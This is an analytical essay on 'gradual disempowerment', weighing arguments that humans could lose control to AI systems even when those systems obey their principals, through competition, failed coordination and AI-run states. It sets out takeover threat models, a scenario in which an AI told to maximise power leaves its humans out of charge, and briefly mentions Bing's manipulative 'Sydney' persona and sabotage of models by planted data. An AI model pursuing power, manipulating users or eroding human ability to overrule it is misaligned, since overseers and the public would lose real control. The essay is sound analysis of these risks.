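On the day that Kulveit (2025) announced *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argued in a comment that humans could lose their relative power peacefully and still be better off, even if AIs pursued goals of their own. He said that when the aristocracy declined, individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become poorer, because the economy was growing. He also said that retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and government support, and that most people don't live in fear of losing everything, even though each is extremely weak compared with everyone else combined, because the law protects them. Barnett added that AIs may have interests that matter morally, so a flourishing AI civilisation might itself be worth having.

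Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have created a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. Barnett's analogy is weak on this point because the people who enforce the law today need its protection themselves. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* describes a property right as often little more than a row in a database, which has force only because a state can and will back it. If AIs ran the state, they would need a reason to keep backing humans' property rights.

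Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, suggests that if AIs owned property too, self-interest could keep them from taking humans' property, because they would fear making their own less secure. In Daniel Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi compares humans to the people of Alaska, who own property worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they don't because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would have less reason to work and invest.

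Filan objected that Alaskans do useful work, while humans in this future might do none. AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, and productive AIs would have no cause for alarm. Assadi answered that a productive AI may later become obsolete and live on its savings, just like the humans, so it would not want to set a precedent that those who produce nothing can lose everything.

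This reply depends on AIs expecting to become obsolete. That expectation depends on continued progress and on older AIs being unable to upgrade themselves indefinitely. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, if AIs can. Filan suspects humans would be harder to upgrade, because engineers can inspect and record far more about an AI than about a brain.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* also argues for giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs can gain from many small trades instead of trying to destroy each other. Unlike that paper, Assadi's proposal allows for AIs that have no use for human labour, in which case humans would live entirely on income from what they own.

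If Assadi is right, people would be safer than the subjects of a generous ruler, because AIs would respect their property even without goodwill toward them. People would also keep real control over what they owned. But someone could fully control a house and a share portfolio while AIs decided nearly everything about the civilisation around them. This is close to Bales's case in which humans flourish on Earth but have no influence over the rest of the galaxy. Barnett's conclusion is about welfare, so it would be a mistake to cite his argument as evidence that humanity will stay in charge.

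Giving AIs property rights to protect human property also conflicts with the argument from capital ownership. Davidson expects humans to keep their share partly because AIs won't own capital. If AIs could own property, the human share could shrink. An optimist who relies more on AI ownership to make human property safer can therefore rely less on its absence to preserve human dominance.

### A stronger version of the argument

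An optimist could repair the original argument by stating the missing premises:

1. Each AI tries to do what its principal wants and tells its principal the truth.
2. Every principal is a person, or a body that people can overrule.
3. Nearly all adults hold enough votes, capital or legal power that whoever runs the most important AIs has to answer to them.
4. People and their governments can make agreements and enforce them, so that many obedient AIs don't produce a result that most people reject.
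5. So what AI does follows wishes that people broadly share, and would change if those wishes changed.
6. People form those wishes themselves, without an AI or a small group being able to dictate them.
7. So people in general remain in control.

Each conclusion now uses "control" in a sense the premises support. People steer, they could change course, and their preferences are decisive. When people disagree, they would still need a fair rule for combining their views, and a complete version of the fourth premise would have to include that rule.

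The third premise is about distribution, and income alone won't satisfy it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give citizens over capital. Under a universal basic income, citizens receive cash but influence companies only by voting for the politicians who regulate and tax those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also act as a shareholder on their behalf. If citizens own shares themselves, they can vote as shareholders without going through the state. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machinery with a switch to shut it down, so that people could strike by withholding capital once they no longer had any labour to withhold.

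Davidson sketches a direct-ownership scheme in which the state would tax AI, give everybody money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. This would secure people's incomes but give them little control if their shares carried no votes. Trammell and Ho also warn against too much pessimism about transfers. Rich countries already spend heavily on elderly and disabled people whose labour is not considered very valuable, and they don't have to stop. This is evidence that people without economic power can be looked after, though the elderly also have votes and working relatives.

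A national scheme would still leave out people in other countries. Trammell points out that poor countries have been catching up by putting underused labour to work with imported machines and know-how. If AI ends this catch-up, countries' relative incomes will depend mostly on how much capital per person they started with. So the premise could hold in the United States and fail in most of the world. For it to hold for all humans, capital, or enforceable rights over it, would have to cross borders.

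The premises about distribution and coordination are also in tension. Davidson thinks coordination would be easy partly because he expects power to be concentrated, so few people would need to agree. But in the repaired argument, nearly all adults have power. When Davidson tries to imagine coordination failing, he pictures hundreds of officials, owners and senior staff, slowed by democratic checks and balances. An optimist therefore can't simply apply Davidson's confidence about a few leaders to a world where power is widely shared.

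Representation might reconcile the two, because a few leaders could negotiate while millions of people kept the power to replace them. The argument would then depend on elections, courts and other institutions still working once governments no longer needed their citizens' labour. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour would weaken the incentive to care about people and make existing powers more effective. Alignment would not restore that incentive, because an AI that faithfully serves an official does not make the official accountable to anyone. Citizens could try to establish strong rights while their labour still gives them bargaining power.

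The leaders might also fail to agree. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* noted that cooperation usually leaves people to bargain over how to split the gains, with no clearly correct answer. The commenter also worried that some would accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleased. Others might have to take similar deals to keep up. Davidson thought this required misalignment, since a leader could hand over control to an AI that represented human interests. The reply was that people could knowingly choose the bad deal for its short-term benefits, even if a better AI were available. A leader who learns the consequences from a truthful AI may still not care about harm to others a century later.

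Optimists can disagree about whether they need the sixth premise, which is about authorship. Someone who shares Davidson's view of value could stop at the fifth, or even settle for good results, but someone who thinks people should set their own ends needs the sixth as well, and it may be the hardest to secure. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* compares people living among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old among adults, who can often change what the child wants just by pointing out consequences or offering new experiences. It suggests that laws might have to protect human minds from some kinds of influence, as they already protect children. But adults write and enforce the laws that protect children, whereas here the people who needed protection would have to write the laws themselves, and they might depend on AI to detect influence too subtle for them to notice.

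## The argument that humans lose control even if AI is aligned

Pessimists can start from the same obedient machines as optimists and reach the opposite conclusion. Kulveit and co-authors allow that every AI might follow its instructions, and argue that people could still lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. The word "control" doesn't appear in any of their six core claims, but the claims rely on several of its senses:

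1. People take part in large systems such as markets and governments, which are fairly well aligned with them, though not automatically. This is a claim about outcome satisfaction, because a system counts as aligned if it gives people what they want.
2. Two things keep the systems aligned: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human labour and thought. This is about steering, some of it unintended.
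3. If the systems need people less, people become less able to align them, and the results may drift away from what people want. The first half concerns counterfactual control and the second half outcome satisfaction.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. This is about outcome satisfaction again.
5. Misalignment in one system makes it worse in others, as when a rich company uses its money to shape the law. This is about steering, because people lose places from which to correct the course.
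6. If the drift goes far enough, people become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable to feed themselves. This is about influence, and about what people could do if they tried.

In a footnote, Kulveit and co-authors define alignment, for AI systems and societies alike, as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want (individually or collectively)". The argument's premise is therefore about whether people get what they want, while its conclusion is about whether they have any power to get it. People can have either one without the other. The planner that kept all 100 adults content was well aligned in this sense during the good years, even if nobody could have overruled it. The five owners who all expanded had all the influence in their country but got a result none of them wanted.

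The sixth claim therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that people who could fix a badly misaligned system would have done so. This premise is plausible if the harm is obvious and lasts for years. Lasting misery would then be good evidence that people could not steer the system, though not that they had no influence over it. The conclusion also depends on who counts as "people", since a single dictator's whims would be enough to prevent disenfranchisement in Bales's sense.

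The definition also makes the claim about aligned AI easy to misread. An AI that satisfied what humanity as a whole wanted would hardly let humanity lose power against its will, so the argument is interesting only for AI that is intent-aligned with a particular user, company or ministry. What people want may also differ from what is good for them. A government that banned cigarettes against its citizens' wishes might serve their interests but not their preferences. The original abstract mentions the systems' implicit alignment with "human interests". The later conference version, *Position*, changes this to "human preferences", which fits the footnote better.

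### Why the economy, culture and the state serve people now

Kulveit and co-authors call alignment explicit when it comes from people's deliberate efforts to direct a system, and implicit when it is a by-product of the system's need for people.

Labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP, measured as income, for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70 per cent of GDP, measured as spending. Kulveit and co-authors take these figures to show that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas mostly work for their own benefit, yet customers in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because they have money from doing useful work of their own. People also steer the economy explicitly when they boycott a company, go on strike or refuse to work in a certain industry. Kulveit and co-authors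 think the implicit influence people have through working and spending matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

But labour's share of income is a poor measure of human control. Most of the rest goes to capital, so as long as people own the capital, a fall in labour's share moves income from workers to owners rather than to AI. Kulveit and co-authors sensibly suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

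The argument about culture draws on the theory of evolution. Beliefs, customs and works of art compete to spread from one person to another. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But even harmful ideas have always needed living people to carry them, and communities that they badly damaged tended to lose out to others. Schools, critics and content moderators also provide explicit alignment.

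AI could pass on ideas without people. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the character ended up in the text that developers use to train later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would play the role after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but this may be an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

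Kulveit and co-authors acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, which complicates defining alignment as satisfying those wants. If AI companions taught everyone to enjoy being powerless, culture would become better aligned by the footnote's standard even as people lost authorship. In an online discussion, someone made a related suggestion to Duvenaud, that sharing the future with AIs might seem less undesirable if people came to regard AIs as people too. Duvenaud agreed that anyone can welcome a takeover by learning to value whoever wins, but asked, "why not just modify your values to be happy with anything at all?"

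A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people some leverage even over a dictator, because police officers can refuse orders and crowds can revolt. In a democracy, elections also explicitly align the state with its citizens. The best evidence about what happens when a state needs its people less comes from rentier states, which live on oil income or other rents. They need little tax from their citizens, who take less part in politics, and their rulers can use this income to keep elites and the army loyal. If AI firms paid most taxes and AI systems staffed the police and the army, any state might come to resemble a rentier state.

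The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state with a large income from sources other than its citizens can still answer to them. But Norwegians also work and pay high taxes, and nobody has yet observed a state that needs neither work nor taxes from its citizens.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but have less and less say in what happens. Kulveit and co-authors describe an economy that is booming by the usual measures while almost all of its activity goes into building computers and running calculations that mean nothing to people. Their cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and media are in some ways more vibrant than ever but whose cultures are still marginal in the states around them. In government, crime might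 fall and public services improve while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

Even if nobody's quality of life fell, Kulveit and co-authors would count the change in the economy as "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends it had chosen. Their comparison is with the future humanity could have had, rather than with the present. Suppose people go from directing a whole economy to directing 1 per cent of one that is 1,000 times larger. They now direct ten times as many resources, but they have no say over the other 99 per cent, which they might have used for their own purposes. How bad that is depends on what the machines do with that share and how well people would have used it, since the case of the five owners shows that holding all the influence can be worth less than it sounds.

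Having a small share hurts people more when they need things whose supply can't grow with the economy, such as land. Duvenaud imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue for them sincerely, and some own index funds. But the representatives can't always take part in business as freely as other humans do, so they become a small constituency with little power. Companies and the government keep bidding for or taxing the forest land until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them. Duvenaud calls this the closest simple analogy found so far and invites people to say where it fails. One way it fails is that people start out owning the city and writing its laws, which the monkeys never did.

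In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for energy, raw materials and land, and suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure people depend on as human customers became less important. Virtual entertainment could be almost free while food was hard to afford. Kulveit and co-authors also include a case in which people resemble cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Because these people's basic needs are met, "absolute" seems to mean having no say in this case and having too little to live on in the others. A claim that absolute disempowerment is likely could mean either, so readers need to know which is intended.

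### From doing less to losing control

The argument depends on the step from "people do less of the work and take fewer of the decisions" to "people lose control". If this means exercised control, the step is immediate, because people who take fewer decisions have less of it by definition. (Doing less work wouldn't be enough, since a landlord can do none and decide everything.)

People might still have counterfactual control, meaning that they could reverse whatever their AIs decide. They might also steer events better through capable AI than they ever did on their own. To show that people would lose these kinds of control, a pessimist has to explain why they wouldn't keep the power to overrule their AIs, and why they couldn't act together to use it. Kulveit and co-authors attribute the first to competition and the second to failed coordination.

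According to this argument, firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind firms that don't. An AI can work without rest, and its owner can copy it for the price of the computers it runs on, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes on human labour and have to meet safety standards and minimum wages, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. People also have less reason to learn a skill they expect a machine to take over, so the supply of human experts may shrink before the machines are ready. States face similar pressure from rivals who use AI for defence and economic planning.

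One reason Kulveit and co-authors give for governments to adopt AI is that rulers may like AI officials, who, if successfully controlled, won't build power bases of their own or refuse orders out of personal conviction. That would give rulers more control and everyone else less, so it supports the conclusion that most people lose control but counts against the conclusion that all humans do. Davidson makes a similar complaint in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that the convincing versions of the story rely on misalignment or end in power concentration.

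In an online exchange, a defender of the argument illustrated the competition premise with two teams. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing but requires that its humans be sure to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power. A critic asked why only one team could survive and why team B should be much weaker. The critic argued that B's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way as A's, as long as it left humans to decide how to use that power in the long run. In the critic's version, team B's humans give up exercised control in the meantime but keep counterfactual control.

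Much then depends on whether B pays for this safeguard once or forever. Suppose firms A and B start with equal wealth. If keeping people in charge costs B a tenth of its wealth at the start, and both firms then grow at the same rate, B will always have 47 per cent of their combined wealth. But if it costs B one percentage point of growth a year, so that A grows at 5 per cent and B at 4, B's share keeps falling, to 28 per cent after 100 years and 5 per cent after 300. Even then, the people in firm B would be far richer than when they started, unless A could use its lead to take what they had.

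Competition of this kind does damage only if people can't agree to restrain it. Kulveit and co-authors argue that although the state might restrain the economy, and culture might restrain the state, each system can also corrupt the others. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. Using one healthy system to correct another can also move the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes AI and supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend more on a state that depends less on them. International agreements are also difficult because countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least power.

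These mechanisms are plausible, but the examples show that coordination can fail, not that it usually does. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking. Kulveit and co-authors could answer that those governments needed healthy workers, and that a future government might not. That would be a fair answer, but the argument about coordination would then depend heavily on the earlier one about reliance on labour.

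The critic of the two-team model also doubted that people at the top would need to coordinate. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power and will vote accordingly, so ordinary selfishness might leave some humans with most of it. The critic granted that everyone could grab for power and all humans could lose it as a result, but saw no plausible case for expecting this. The example of the five owners doesn't provide one, because although they all end up poorer, each still has a firm and an AI that will obey. To show that every human would lose control, a pessimist has to explain how competition between people transfers power to something that isn't a person. The defender thought that bureaucracies and automated decision systems already gain power this way, and that AI would make the problem worse.

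### Whether more obedient AI would be enough

The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power even if developers align AI with its users. One reader objected that a strong enough form of corrigibility would solve the problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* recounts a 2014 proposal to look for ways of making highly capable AIs corrigible, or "able to be corrected", in the hope that they would reliably cooperate with their programmers despite being imperfectly aligned. The piece describes corrigibility as an especially difficult goal to train into an AI and predicts that the difficulty will grow.

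The reader used "corrigible" to mean something more demanding than open to correction. A corrigible AI would act as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair carried by other people. People wouldn't hand decisions to such an AI, because it would make them better at deciding. The reader admitted that the idea was still far from a technical plan.

If it worked, each user would keep exercised and counterfactual control over what their own AI did, and probably authorship too. But it would have to be available to everyone, because enhancing only the five owners' abilities would do nothing for the other 95 adults. It might not help the owners much either, since they already direct their AIs perfectly and still expand in ways that leave them all worse off.

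Duvenaud replied in the same discussion that even fully aligned personal representatives wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. Duvenaud wasn't certain, and said the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In one of Duvenaud's examples, several small states in an arms race each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to positions they couldn't back down from, while the states with weaker diplomats refused any complicated deal for fear of being tricked.

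The example of the five owners shows why the question may not have a single answer. Every owner still loses 2 from each expansion, but better AI raises the gain to the owner who expands.

| Gain from expanding | Each gets if all expand | Each gets if all hold back | Extra for an owner who breaks the deal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

As the gain rises from 3 to 9, the value to each owner of an agreement to hold back falls from 7 to 1 a year, while the value of being the only one to break it rises from 1 to 7. A fine large enough to deter cheating would also have to rise. But AI could make treaties easier to write and cheating easier to detect. Smarter owners would coordinate better if AI helped more with enforcement than with expansion, and might coordinate worse otherwise.

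Duvenaud says people may be fine if avoiding a destructive race takes little sacrifice, but if it takes a lot, they might knowingly enter one. He also accepts that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, and credits Ryan Greenblatt and others with pointing out that AIs working for a person or organisation would at some point start working on this problem for them. This is a serious reply, because an assistant that cares about its user's wishes has a reason to warn of such a race and look for a way out, but it offers less to people who have no capable AI working for them.

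It is also not always clear whose wishes the AI would be trying to satisfy. Duvenaud imagines a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some people want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so it receives a muddled mix of instructions, which factions then compete to edit. The AI fails to arrange cooperation with other countries and ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. This can happen without any AI disobeying, because the failure lies in how people combine their instructions, as it did for the committee that voted on the water system.

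### Whether people would resist

People who are losing power may notice and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticised gradual scenarios for leaving out the social mechanisms through which this could happen. Jedlička discusses Kulveit and co-authors' scenario alongside one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička reads both as containing only feedback that makes matters worse, and as treating technology as the driver of events and most people as onlookers.

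Jedlička expects organised conflict instead. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI, and opponents have tried to sabotage models by planting bad data. Psychologists have found that people who feel someone is taking away a valued freedom often try to get it back, a response called reactance. Others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, so society could split into opposing camps. Countries would also differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

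Jedlička adds that people may act long before AI is advanced enough to replace them. If enough of them expect a technological turning point, their reaction could redirect or halt AI development. A warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it.

Kulveit and co-authors discuss elections, strikes, regulation and revolution, all of which restrain institutions, and argue that AI would weaken them. They also propose countermeasures. Jedlička therefore goes a little too far in saying that the scenario has no restraining feedback. Jedlička's objection that they give little attention to how people would respond to the process itself is stronger. Their main answer is that a state with AI police and surveillance could predict unrest and suppress it.

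Jedlička's cases also offer limited reassurance, because strikes rely on the kind of leverage that Kulveit and co-authors expect people to lose. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, but it may not come early enough, since rising wealth could hide what people are losing. Jedlička concedes that today's protests are not large enough to stop the spread of AI, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. The critique gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth and uniform, but it doesn't show how the struggle would end.

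### The argument with its premises filled in

The six claims can be narrowed to an argument that survives most of these criticisms:

1. AI systems do nearly all the work and take most decisions, and each tries to do what its principal wants.
2. Keeping people able to overrule these systems has a cost that never ends, and organisations that stop paying it can take business, land or power from those that continue.
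3. People fail to agree on and enforce a rule that makes everyone pay, even with the help of aligned AI, while institutions still need their labour, taxes and military service.
4. Once institutions stop needing these things, votes, property and court rulings can no longer make them change course.
5. So the institutions would stay on their course even if most people wanted a different one, which means that most people have lost counterfactual control and can't steer.
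6. The people at the top face the same competition, and any who try to change course lose their positions.
7. So no human, and no body of humans, can change the course.

In this version, "control" always means the power to change what happens. The argument no longer relies on inferring a loss of power from a loss of satisfaction, and it doesn't require people to be poor or unhappy.

Someone who accepts the first five lines but rejects the sixth would expect most people to lose control while a few keep it. The sixth line is the hardest to support, for the reasons that Davidson and the critic of the two-team model give. But a pessimist who worries mainly about ordinary people doesn't need the sixth line.

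Rising living standards would not count against the argument, because living standards would also rise under relative disempowerment. A falling labour share would not be enough to confirm it either. Kulveit and co-authors suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, how much popular content people create and how complex laws become. These mostly measure how much AI does and how much people do, so they could all move in the predicted direction while people kept the power to overrule every machine. Kulveit and co-authors also suggest measuring how well democratic mechanisms still change outcomes, which is more useful here.

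Several observations would count against particular premises. The second would look doubtful if firms in almost fully automated industries gave people a tested power to overrule their AIs and held their market share for decades. The third would look doubtful if rival states kept to a verified limit on AI after breaking it had become very profitable. The fourth would also look doubtful if a government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI firms lost an election and left office, and its successor reversed a policy those firms wanted to keep. A leader who ordered a costly change of course, got it, and was still in power ten years later would be a counterexample to the sixth.

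These tests are hard to time. States still depend on workers and taxpayers, so a successful reversal today is weak evidence about the fourth premise. Once that dependence ends, a failed reversal might come too late for anyone to act on it. Researchers could start sooner with oil states, which already need unusually little from their residents, and compare those where people can still remove their rulers with those where they can't.
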